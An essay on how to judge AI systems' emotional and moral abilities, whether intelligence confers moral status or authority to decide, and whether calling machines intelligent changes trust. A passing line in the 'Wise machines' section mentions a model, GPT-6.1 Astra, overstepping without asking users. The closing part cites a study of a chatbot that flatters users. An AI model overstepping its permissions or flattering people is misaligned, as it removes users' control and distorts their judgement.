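In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five multiple-choice tests that psychologists had designed for people. Charm can't raise a score on these tests, because the model only picks an answer from a list. In two of the tests, it picks what somebody in a story is probably feeling. In the other three, it picks the best way to handle an emotion, either one's own or somebody else's. In one question, a colleague tells you in tears that he has lost his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he is calmer and being late, and cancelling the meeting to take him for coffee.

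The models averaged 81 per cent. The people psychologists first tried the tests on, mostly undergraduates, averaged 56 per cent. Each model took every test ten times, and its scores hardly varied.

These scores are better evidence of an ability than a reader's preference is, because they cover many questions and stay steady when the model retakes the test. But a steady score on the same questions doesn't show that the ability carries over to other situations. Several of the tests have all their questions online, so the models may have been trained on some of them. The answer keys are also debatable. On the test with the tearful colleague, the key follows a theory of conflict management, and the human average was 45 per cent. Some kind people may have lost marks because they disagreed with the theory.

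To see whether a model could do more than recognize right answers, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Raters judged that 88 per cent of its new situations were not very similar to any of the old ones. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new ones. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the two versions were equally difficult, but that is true only of the average. The model could write plausible questions about feelings, but it was not good at matching the difficulty of each test. On one test the score rose from 69 to 93 per cent with the new questions, and on another it fell from 68 to 47.

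Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' answers carefully, as consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions. They go further when they suggest that such systems can reliably perform at their best in every interaction, without the moods and tiredness that make people's behaviour uneven. But nobody in the study was upset, so it didn't test whether the models would notice when someone is. A high score also doesn't show good intentions, since the telephone swindler would probably get one too.

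### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, the philosopher Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues there and at several universities proposed a different way to test models in *Nature*. They distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving those answers for the reasons that make them acceptable. Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that "you can perform well but not understand". OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* explains the proposal with the example of a student who performs well in an exam by copying from a neighbour.

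*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for what the speaker actually says. The distinction is usually used to excuse people's mistakes, since a tired woman who muddles a sentence still knows her language. Haas and colleagues use it mainly to describe the opposite possibility, that a model's answers are better than its grasp of the subject.

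They call this possibility the *facsimile problem*. A model may produce what looks like moral reasoning by imitating the text it learned from, which includes many published dilemmas and discussions of them. So they suggest testing a model on cases it is unlikely to have seen in training. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child would be the son's half-brother, and a model that reacts to words about sex and family might condemn the donation as incest, although the reasons against incest mostly don't apply.

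Another difficulty is that a moral judgement depends on many details at once, and a tester has to know which should matter. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not when it keeps her surprise party secret. A competent model should change its answer when told about the party, but not when told that the lie took place on a Tuesday rather than a Monday.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests give a model a story in which the moral features are easy to see, and then mark only its verdict. Their own test scores a model on whether it picks out what matters, gives each thing the right weight, explains why it matters, reaches a coherent judgement, and notices when it needs more information. The last of these is easy to overlook. If a woman asks whether she should lend her brother money, a good adviser might first ask what happened the last time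 she lent him some.

### Would he have to own up?

Tom borrows a friend's car and scrapes the door, and the friend hasn't noticed. Does Tom have to tell him? The table gives the answers of three imaginary models, Ash, Cedar and Elm, to the original story and four altered versions.

| Version of the story | Ash | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The car is blue, not red | Yes | No | Yes |
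| It happened on a Tuesday, not a Monday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "No" comes before "yes" in the list of answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| The friend is scrapping the car tomorrow and has said that he doesn't care about scratches | No | No | Yes |

A tester who used only the original story would give all three models the same mark. The altered versions show that Cedar's answer depends on the colour of the car and the order of the options, so its "yes" to the original was partly luck. Elm says yes to every version, even when the friend has made it clear that he doesn't care. It might be applying a strict rule about honesty, or it might say yes to any question. Only Ash changes its answer when something important changes and keeps it otherwise.

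Cedar's mistakes are realistic. Haas and colleagues describe models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. Some models also give different answers when the story stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked two OpenAI models, 1,000 times each, whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, saving several people and killing one. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and otherwise avoided a clear answer or refused to give one. Two of its clear answers picked at random would disagree almost half the time. The other model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time.

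A tester therefore has to ask about each version of Tom's story many times. If a model's answers to the original are as mixed as GPT-4o's were, we can't tell from a single "no" about the blue car whether colour affected the answer. Nor is o1-mini's near-perfect consistency evidence of competence on its own, any more than Elm's is.

Ash could still have been lucky. A model that tossed a coin for each of the five versions would match Ash's answers one time in 32. With twenty versions, the chance would be about one in a million. A long series can therefore rule out luck, but it can rule out memory only if the stories are new.

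Consistency also can't show that a model responds to the right considerations. A model could ignore the car's colour and the day of the week, yet answer that Tom must own up only if there was a camera in the street. Its answers would be perfectly consistent, but they would depend only on whether he will get caught. To mark it down, a tester must already have decided that getting caught isn't what makes owning up right.

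That decision is easy here, but some details are in dispute. If Tom's friend were also his uncle, some families would think that he owed him more candour, and others that he could let it go. Haas and colleagues regard such cultural differences as a separate problem that a clever test can't solve, and suggest that we may need an international effort to write tests for different cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute by measuring competence through structural conditions, without using human answers as the standard or first choosing the values a model should have. This may help find incoherent models, but the model that worries about cameras could well be coherent.

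Researchers also disagree about how well present models reason morally. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers have overstated the evidence against them, partly because open-ended questions didn't draw out everything the models could say. When leading models and people each wrote marking schemes for the moral analysis of a case, the models' schemes contained 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones. Identifying the relevant considerations is part of moral competence, but someone who can list them all may still decide on irrelevant grounds.

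May doesn't believe that current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He also says that people who talk about models' "moral expertise" presume a capacity for which there are no tests yet. Without such tests, it seems safer to say that nobody knows how much competence the models have than to deny that they have any. The question matters in practice because someone who wants a model to help decide which patients receive donated organs can't check its answer to every possible case in advance. Haas and colleagues argue that competence would be the best evidence that the model will keep answering well.

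Philosophers would disagree about whether this competence amounts to understanding. A functionalist would say that if Ash kept this up over thousands of new cases, it understood a good deal about honesty. Searle would disagree, because the man in the room could follow rules for ignoring colours and paying attention to scrapyards without understanding the cases. But the proposal answers part of Block's worry, since it tests what a model's answers depend on and uses cases that nobody could have put in a table.

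*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that some people use "moral competence" in a stronger sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and says that current models don't have it. Tom's story couldn't show whether Ash has this kind of competence, because Ash might give the right answer in every version without caring whether Tom owns up.

### Wise machines

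*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that engineers should aim for wisdom as well as good judgement about single cases. The group includes Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who studies wisdom, and Melanie Mitchell, who criticized researchers for giving their programs flattering names. They treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve because the future is too uncertain or the people involved want different things.

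Some of these strategies, such as rules of thumb, deal with the problem directly. Others are forms of *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking, such as recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, looking at a situation from other people's points of view, and balancing conflicting views. Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition. They expect that improving it would make the systems more dependable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, and safer.

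Suppose a widower is becoming forgetful and his three children can't agree on whether he should go on living alone. His daughter, who has no formula for deciding, starts with the smallest change that might help and gets someone to come in at lunchtime. She realizes that she sees him only on Sundays, when he is at his best, so she asks his neighbour how he is the rest of the week. She also asks her father what he is most afraid of. A machine could do much the same for a family that consulted it, and engineers could measure how well it did.

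The obvious objection is that this turns wisdom back into performance. Suppose the daughter wants her father's house. She still starts with a small change, because a large one would alarm her brothers. She asks the neighbour what time of day her father is most confused. She finds out what he fears most and uses it to get him to sign. Aristotle would call her clever, not wise, but she would get full marks on a test that scored only her strategies, because she has handled uncertainty and conflicting views very skilfully.

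Psychologists who study wisdom know about this difficulty. In 2020 Grossmann and other researchers published a common model of wisdom that included moral aspirations as well as metacognition. Engineers could also add good aims to their definition of a wise machine. But someone would have to decide which aims are good, and the strategies don't determine that.

The strategies are worth having whatever anyone calls them. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been better at recognizing what it didn't know, it might have stopped to ask users before overstepping. This is a good reason to build systems with that ability, but calling them "well calibrated" or "careful" would make a family less likely to believe that one is wise.

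The strategies may also improve people's aims. The daughter who sets out to learn what frightens her father may end up feeling sorry for him and forget about the house. That happens because people have feelings that someone else's fear can affect. A machine could become much better at describing the father's point of view without any such change, and its score for perspective-taking would go up either way.

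## Does greater intelligence give a being higher moral status or a right to decide?

Even if a machine got full marks on every test of wisdom, it wouldn't follow that it mattered more than a forgetful widower or had a right to decide where he lives. The first is a question about moral status and the second is about authority, and something can have either without the other. For example, a mouse's pain matters although nobody would put a mouse in charge, and drivers ought to stop at a red traffic light even though the light has no interests.

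### Newton and his neighbours

In February 1809, President Thomas Jefferson thanked the French bishop Henri Grégoire for a book about Black writers. Many years earlier, Jefferson had published doubts about whether Black people were by nature as intelligent as white people. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, he says he would like to see those doubts refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He adds that Isaac Newton's greater understanding didn't make him lord of other people's persons or property.

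Jefferson's February letter argues that Newton's superior understanding gave him no claim over other people. Jefferson's conduct was much worse than his argument. He held hundreds of people in slavery during his life, and by October he was sneering at Bishop Grégoire's evidence. *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow* calls Grégoire credulous and hints that Benjamin Banneker, a Black astronomer who published almanacs, had help from a neighbour. By the principle of the February letter, whether Banneker had help made no difference to anybody's rights.

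In *All Animals Are Equal*, the philosopher Peter Singer applies the same principle to the way people treat animals. He asks how greater intelligence could entitle humans to exploit animals if it doesn't entitle one human to use another. He thinks that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, and that a being has interests if it can suffer or enjoy things. This doesn't mean treating everyone alike, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting. But it does have an interest in not being kicked, and its lower intelligence doesn't make the kick hurt less.

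Intelligence can still affect which interests a being has. A woman who learns on Monday that she will have a painful operation on Friday may dread it all week, while her dog, due at the vet's the same day, sleeps soundly. Her dread matters because it is unpleasant, not because it requires intelligence. And the dog may be worse off on Friday, since nobody can explain to him that the pain will stop.

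Jefferson's example doesn't rule out every link between intelligence and status. Newton's neighbours could all think and talk, so someone might say that a being needs a certain amount of intelligence to have full rights, and that intelligence beyond that makes no difference. Philosophers have tested this claim by considering human beings who may not have that amount.

### McMahan and Kittay

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, discusses human beings who are conscious but whose mental abilities and inborn potential are no higher than those of the most mentally developed animals. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody in our society suggests killing a human being with the same abilities, even to save several lives. People usually explain animals' lower status by their lack of abilities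 such as self-consciousness or acting for reasons, but these human beings lack those abilities too.

McMahan thinks nobody has shown how to reconcile the two beliefs. He ties status largely to psychological capacities, so he concludes that people have overestimated the difference between these human beings and animals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out, he believes that most of the revision should be to our beliefs about animals. He admits, though, that his argument could lead people to treat disabled people worse. He tells campaigners for the rights of severely disabled people that, to be consistent, they should be vegetarians.

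The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay rejects the comparison. Her daughter Sesha can't speak or read, and can't walk without help, but she loves music, bathing, good food and company. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), Kittay argues that the ability to give and receive care is a source of human dignity no less than the capacity for reason. She also objects to treating independence as the normal condition. Everybody starts life completely dependent on others, most people end it that way, and illness can make anyone dependent in between. In her view, asking whether Sesha is intelligent enough to count wrongly assumes that everyone else is independent.

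Kittay doubts that anyone fits McMahan's description, since people who can't speak may understand more than tests show. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* roughly estimates that McMahan's arguments would concern 50,000 to 75,000 people in the United States if they applied to half of those with profound intellectual disabilities, but nobody knows how many people fit his description.

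Kittay has also compared humanity to a family, whose members belong to it whatever their abilities. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) objects that people treat their pets as family, care for them when they are sick and mourn them when they die, yet Kittay doesn't give pets full moral status. It concludes that she and McMahan both start from firm convictions about who must be included. This objection to the family comparison seems right. If belonging depends on loving relationships, some dogs belong, and if it depends on having human parents, the relationships aren't what matters.

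McMahan's view, by contrast, seems to give too little protection to newborn babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* suggests that no existing theory gives full moral status to babies and severely disabled people without also giving it to most animals. Religious believers can avoid this problem by holding, as the Catholic Church does, that human dignity does not depend on ability, but that answer persuades only people who share the belief.

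McMahan and Kittay disagree about whether a being can have too little mental ability for full moral status, but their disagreement doesn't support the view that the most intelligent matter most. McMahan says he knows of nobody who thinks that moral status rises in proportion to mental ability.

### Acting on reasons

On the Kantian view, a being's moral status comes from *rational agency*, the capacity to act on reasons. This explains why minds matter without ranking Newton above his neighbours. For example, a shopkeeper who finds a wallet in his shop might be tempted to keep the money, but then think of the owner, decide that keeping it would be wrong, and run after her. He might be hopeless at mathematics, but he can judge whether something is worth doing and act on that judgment as well as Newton could. A swindler has this capacity too, which is partly why we can blame him.

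So rational agency is different from performing well at a task. A chess engine finds excellent moves, but it doesn't consider whether to play. Having more of the abilities involved in rational agency also doesn't seem to bring a higher moral status. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, compared this sort of property to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge.

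*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the properties philosophers propose as the basis for moral status come in degrees, so a theory still has to justify both its choice of property and the amount it requires. Children, for example, become able to act on reasons gradually. If a small difference around the age of three matters so much, it is odd that the enormous difference between Newton and the shopkeeper doesn't matter at all.

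A Kantian could answer that people above a certain level of intelligence can make promises and owe each other explanations, and that these relationships don't come in degrees. A promise would have bound Newton no more than it binds the shopkeeper. This seems a good answer for adults, but it doesn't cover babies or perhaps Sesha. Kantians who want to include them have to add something, such as the idea that a trustee can speak for somebody who can't give reasons herself.

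McMahan asks whether there could be another threshold of moral status above ours. He imagines "supra-persons", genetically enhanced beings whose mental abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of any animal. Suppose that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it is the sole way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it not implausible that it would be permissible to kill one of us to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, and that killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 of us, or even 2,000.

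But he also supposes that supra-persons live much longer than we do and have a greater capacity for well-being. Those differences alone could explain the numbers, because a supra-person who is killed loses more. If supra-persons differed from us only in being better at solving problems, the case for saving one of them before one of us would be much weaker.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that someone with more of the capacities that make us persons would be an enhanced person, not a being of a higher kind. People already differ greatly in these capacities without differing in status. McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right, but he thinks enhancement might also produce an entirely new capacity, such as the ability to experience other people's mental states directly while also reflecting on them from one's own point of view. He says that the belief that nobody could ever outrank us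 is "too congenial to be true", though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing. Even on his account, a being wouldn't have higher moral status just because it was better than us at the tasks we already do.

### What would make a machine matter?

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future. A system might matter because it is conscious, and so perhaps able to suffer, or because it is an agent with goals of its own that it can reflect on. The report doesn't claim that any system is or will be conscious or an agent of this kind. It asks AI companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for these features, and prepare policies for systems that might matter morally. Some companies have begun to act, including Anthropic,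 which in 2025 let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare.

Neither route depends on how well a system performs tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any hen, but a hen in a cramped cage has a moral claim on us that the calculator lacks. Making the calculator a billion times more powerful would make it more useful, but it would give nobody a reason for concern about how it feels.

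Capability might still be indirect evidence of these other things. It is better evidence of agency than of sentience, the capacity to have good or bad experiences, because some abilities are part of agency. Suppose a system works on a project for several weeks, notices that two of its aims conflict, gives one up, can explain why, and sticks to the decision when someone tries to persuade it otherwise. It has done some of what an agent does, and that is relevant evidence, though it remains uncertain whether the system has goals of its own or has only imitated someone who does.

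The link between performance and sentience is weaker and depends on how the system acquired the ability. Biologists have found that hermit crabs tolerate a mild electric shock more readily when they are in a better shell. This is some evidence that crabs feel pain, since a reflex wouldn't vary with the quality of the shell, and crabs can't have learned the behavior from descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from millions of descriptions of pain, so it could describe a headache convincingly whether or not it felt anything.

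Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a system is sentient. If the system would describe pain just as well without being sentient, its description shouldn't change her estimate. If she found some behaviour that was four times as likely in a sentient system as in one that wasn't, her estimate should rise to about 17 per cent, because the odds would rise from 1:19 to 4:19. A high score on a law exam is much more like the description of pain. It could become evidence of sentience if a system could get that score only by being organized in a way that a good theory connects with consciousness, but only because the score would show that the system was organized that way.

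*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on sentience. It uses Rawls's political account of a person as someone with two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. A conception of the good is a view of what is worth pursuing in life. The paper claims that an AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both powers, and that it would then be a person and deserve more than a being that was only sentient.

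Many people will find it hard to believe that a being that feels nothing can be wronged, because it is unclear what could be bad for it. *Artificial Persons* offers a possible answer, which is that a man can be wronged without feeling it. If his brother promises to look after his letters but sells them, the man has been betrayed even if he never finds out. A sceptic would say that the betrayal is bad only because the man is the sort of being who would mind. The dispute is about whether minding something requires feeling, which no benchmark could settle.

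If a machine did turn out to be a person, it would be our equal, with the same claim as anyone else to a say in common decisions. Giving each copy of it a vote would cause difficulties, however, because a company could quickly start a million copies. A claim to a larger say would have to rest on something other than personhood, and people usually rest it on knowledge.

### The expert/boss fallacy

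Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding people. He separates this from legitimacy, which is about whether issuing and enforcing the commands is permissible. A robber with a gun can force people to obey but has neither authority nor legitimacy.

Estlund denies that people get authority simply by knowing what should be done, and he calls the belief that they do the *expert/boss fallacy*. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" His target is a very old argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets it out roughly like this:

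1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

The argument for rule by those who know best is valid. Unlike the argument that the more intelligent should guide the less intelligent, it uses its terms in the same sense throughout and is about real knowledge, not test results. Estlund accepts that political questions have true answers and that some people know them better than others do, so he disputes the premise linking knowledge to authority, which is that those who know should rule.

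He tested that premise on religion in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists deserved more influence. If whoever knows what should be done may force others to do it, then, as Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) points out, we could find out whether Catholics have a right to rule simply by deciding whether Catholicism is true. Most people think this can't be right, and that an atheist could object to Catholic rule even if there were a God and the Pope knew his will. The argument is no better if we replace "Catholics" with "economists" or "the system that got the highest score".

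Estlund argues that a claim to expertise justifies power only if it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. He excludes the crazy and the vicious from that range, so a racist can't block a law by refusing to accept that people are equal. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe the two usual objections to epistocracy. The first is that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. The second is that the experts, even if everyone could agree on who they are, may share some bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good.

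Caplan controlled for race, class and sex in his research on what educated people believe. Estlund replied that we control for these biases only because somebody discovered them, and that there may be others we haven't found. His point applies more strongly to an AI system, because its makers chose its training data and which answers to reward, and nobody can list everything else it learned.

The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a reply from Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy. He agrees that expertise alone doesn't give someone a right to rule. But voters exercise power over each other, so he asks what entitles ignorant voters to that power. He argues that uninformed and irrational people should lose the vote because nobody should have to live under their decisions, which doesn't require showing that experts have a right to rule. However, somebody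 has to decide who is uninformed, and excluding many voters would give the rest much more power, even if nobody claims they are entitled to it.

A critic could also say that democracy fails Estlund's test, because some reasonable people don't accept it. Estlund thinks fairness alone doesn't justify democracy, since tossing a coin would also be fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict is binding even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. He claims that democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures that reasonable people could accept. The second claim is hard to check, and it would need rechecking if people came to accept a more accurate procedure.

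*Authority and Expertise* makes a more practical objection to rule by experts. People benefit from obeying an expert only if they can identify one more easily than they can work out the answer themselves, and in politics they often can't. This is much less of a problem when an expert has a public record that anyone can check, as some AI systems could.

### Facts, means and ends

We defer to doctors, and it would be foolish to decide a diagnosis by vote. Suppose a violinist has a tumour in her neck. Her surgeon tells her that nine in ten patients like her are alive five years after surgery, and seven in ten after treatment with drugs alone. She should believe him, because he knows the facts and she doesn't. If she chooses surgery, she should also let him decide where to cut, which is a question about means.

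But the surgery would leave two fingers of her left hand numb, and she would never play again. The surgeon knows nothing that settles whether an extra two chances in ten of being alive is worth that. He may know something relevant, for example that most musicians he has treated were happier afterwards than they had expected, and she would be wise to listen. But it is still up to her to decide what she wants her life to be like. Even if he were right that she ought to have the operation, he would have no right to perform it against her will. Estlund observes that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise.

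A government can't ask each citizen for consent in this way, because a bypass that benefits one person exposes another to noise. But the three questions are still separate, as a harder case shows.

### The hospital in the valley

Suppose a planning system has forecast the number of emergency patients at each hospital in a region for the last hundred weeks. On average its forecasts were wrong by 4 per cent, and those of the region's best official by 11 per cent. That record justifies quite a lot:

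- The hospitals should normally use the system's forecast when they decide how many nurses need to work next week.
- An official who overrides the forecast should have to give a reason, such as a factory fire that the system has no data on.
- The region should find out whether the system is as good at similar questions, such as how many patients will come next month.

An official who ignored the forecasts because he didn't like taking advice from a computer would be risking patients' lives out of vanity.

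Now the system recommends closing the valley's emergency department at night and moving its staff to the city. The table gives the system's estimates of how many people would die each year while waiting for emergency treatment.

| | Both stay open | Valley closes at night |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the city (400,000 people) | 60 | 50 |
| Deaths in the valley (20,000 people) | 4 | 8 |
| Total deaths | 64 | 58 |
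| City deaths per 10,000 people | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Valley deaths per 10,000 people | 2 | 4 |

Closing the department would save six lives a year. It would also double the risk to people in the valley, who were already worse off than people in the city. The system's record leaves several questions open:

- Are these estimates any good? The system has shown that it can predict how many patients will arrive while the hospitals stay as they are. Predicting what happens after one of them closes is a different task, and officials would need evidence about that.
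- Is it acceptable to save ten people in the city at the cost of four in the valley?
- How much should the region spend to avoid having to choose?
- Who will explain the decision to people in the valley, and how can they get it reversed?

A better record could resolve only the question about the estimates. With the same estimates, the system would recommend closing the department if engineers had set it to minimize total deaths, but keeping both open if they had set it to minimize the risk in the worst-off place. So if the region simply follows the recommendation, it is accepting an engineer's decision about which goal to pursue, which the engineer may have made without noticing.

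Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought people should not hand over decisions like this one to computers. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes his 1976 book of that name, in which he separates deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which people can eventually program a computer to do. Choosing requires judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical things like emotions. Finding the cheapest way to staff two departments would be deciding, and accepting a higher risk for the valley would be choosing. Weizenbaum held that we should never let computers make important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. *The Limits of Computation* returns to his book to understand ChatGPT.

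The distinction is useful, but his reason for the ban is not secure enough to support it. He predicts that machines will "always" lack wisdom and compassion, which might turn out to be false, and human officials sometimes lack compassion too. Even if a machine did become wise and compassionate, Estlund's question would remain, because compassion doesn't give anyone the authority to make decisions for others, such as closing the valley's emergency department, on their own.

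### What refusing costs

One objection is that people die when somebody refuses help from a better decision-maker. If the region keeps both departments open and the estimates are right, sixty more people will die over ten years than if it closed one. Their families might not be comforted to hear that the decision was legitimate.

This objection is serious but easily misapplied. The region's council can study the estimates, ask people in the valley what they think and then close the department, so insisting that the council decide needn't cause any deaths. The council can also delegate a whole class of decisions. If the system is better at choosing which ambulance to send, and a committee would take an hour to choose, the council should probably leave the choice to the system and review the results every month. Ambulance drivers would then have to follow the system's instructions because the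 council had told them to, and the council could change its mind.

When the council says no and is wrong, it does real harm. Estlund accepts that legitimate procedures sometimes bind people to bad decisions. If a democracy passes a tax that is higher than justice allows, but does so after a proper debate, he thinks the taxpayer still has to pay it. He says there must be limits but doesn't try to specify them. On his account, a procedure has authority partly because it tends to get things right, so a council that rejected good forecasts year after year would weaken its claim to decide.

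Estlund also thinks that a person can sometimes come under an authority without agreeing to it, because it would be wrong to refuse. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and orders the passengers to help the injured. A passenger isn't excused by saying he never agreed to take orders from her. Someone could similarly argue that it would be wrong to refuse the orders of a machine that would save many lives.

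A more intelligent machine might have a right to decide in an emergency, if nothing else could organize a rescue. But when a flight attendant is in charge of passengers stranded on a beach, it isn't because she is the cleverest person there. One of the passengers may be much better at organizing a rescue. He should tell her his plan, and she should listen. If she doesn't, and two people die whom he could have saved, she will have made a terrible mistake, but she will still have been the one in charge.

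## Does calling a machine intelligent change what people and institutions do?

People who hear a machine called intelligent might defer to it, even though the word gives it no right to decide anything. In experiments, the name researchers gave a system changed people's impressions of it and sometimes how much they trusted it, though they trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm". Describing a system in humanlike terms made little difference. Calling a machine intelligent has had clearer effects in contracts, where the word can determine who gets money and control.

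### One system, several names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 622 participants one of two stories about a worker named Chris. In the first, Chris works in a factory, and a system decides which part of the machinery he should check for wear, with no human reviewing the decision. In the second, the system rates his telephone calls with customers. Each participant saw only one name for the system, which was "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer program", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". Some read about a human manager instead. Participants were asked how fair this was and how much they trusted the system or manager to do the task well.

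Overall, people trusted a system more when it was called an algorithm, a robot or a statistical model than when it was called artificial intelligence, and they thought it was fairer when it was called an algorithm or a statistical model. But the effect depended on the job. Of the six names, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for judging telephone calls and the worst for assigning checks. Answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just, including whether it was free of bias, did not differ between the names.

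In a separate study, the same researchers gave each of 397 people one of ten names, without a story. People rated artificial intelligence as more complex than a computer and more humanlike than most of the other things named. They also rated it as more capable than machine learning, even though engineers use machine learning to build most of what they call AI. The researchers then asked whether the thing named would do thirteen jobs, such as forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness, better or worse than a person. The name made no significant difference to these answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison with human beings may lead people to lump all the names together as "not a human".

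The name "artificial intelligence" made systems seem more capable in general than several other names did, but it didn't make people expect better work on any particular job. People also trusted a system with that name less when it had power over Chris. This doesn't fit well with the view that the word simply makes people deferential.

### Machines that "think" and "decide"

Melanie Mitchell worried more about engineers' everyday shorthand, such as saying that a program "reads" or "thought it would win", than about the name of the field. Researchers call such language *anthropomorphic* because it attributes human characteristics to something nonhuman. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether this language makes people trust a product more. They invented eight pairs of products, including two drones and two personal assistants, and wrote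 a humanlike and a plain description of each product. For every pair, 954 participants read the humanlike description of one product and the plain description of the other, then chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give better results.

People chose the product with the humanlike description about 51 per cent of the time on either question, which is not significantly different from half. Recommendation systems and personal assistants were exceptions. In the first of two rounds, the researchers described these products with words about thinking, such as "know" and "believe", and 56.5 per cent of choices about personal trust went to the humanlike version. In the second round they used words about acting, such as "choose" and "monitor", and the figure was 55 per cent. When they moved the words about thinking to other products, the preference disappeared. The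 preference seems to have depended more on the product than on the kind of humanlike language.

The participants had to choose one product from each pair, and many said they had picked the lesser of two evils. Somebody who trusts neither drone may choose the one that would do less harm if it failed, regardless of how it is described. The products also seem to have kept the same names in both versions, including the name IntelliTrade.

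In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 American participants questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another pair of texts described recommendation systems as either "smart engines" or "complex sets of algorithms".

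Hou and colleagues asked about five things:

- who is to blame when AI causes harm
- whether people might lose control of AI
- whether it will replace human workers
- whether safety testing works
- whether AI is good for society overall

The humanlike wording had little or no effect on the answers. Another 97 participants read articles warning that AI could be catastrophic, and those articles did change their views in a single sitting. This makes the null result more informative than most, because readers could be persuaded but the choice of verbs wasn't enough to do it.

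Hou and colleagues allow that humanlike language might have more effect when repeated over years. A child who grows up hearing that the family's chatbot "knows" things is exposed to far more of this language than a paid participant who reads a few articles. Changing more than a few words in how a system is presented can also have more effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the companion framing influenced which mental capacities people attributed to the models.

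### What people say and what they do

These experiments measured ratings and choices on a screen, and people don't always act on such answers. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Before one set of clicks, the researchers told them AI would correct their jerky movements. Before another, the researchers strapped a fake sensor to each student's wrist and said AI would adjust the mouse to their heart rate and sweat. The students expected to do better with either kind of help, but they were no faster or more accurate, and afterwards they didn't find the mouse easier to use. With so few students, the study could have missed a small effect.

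Experiments on advice bear more directly on the worry that people will defer to machines. Von Felten and colleagues mention one by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not whether they took its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for warnings. Its 2,610 participants discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A basic notice that the chatbot was an AI did not measurably change what they thought of it. Sterner warnings lowered their trust slightly but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

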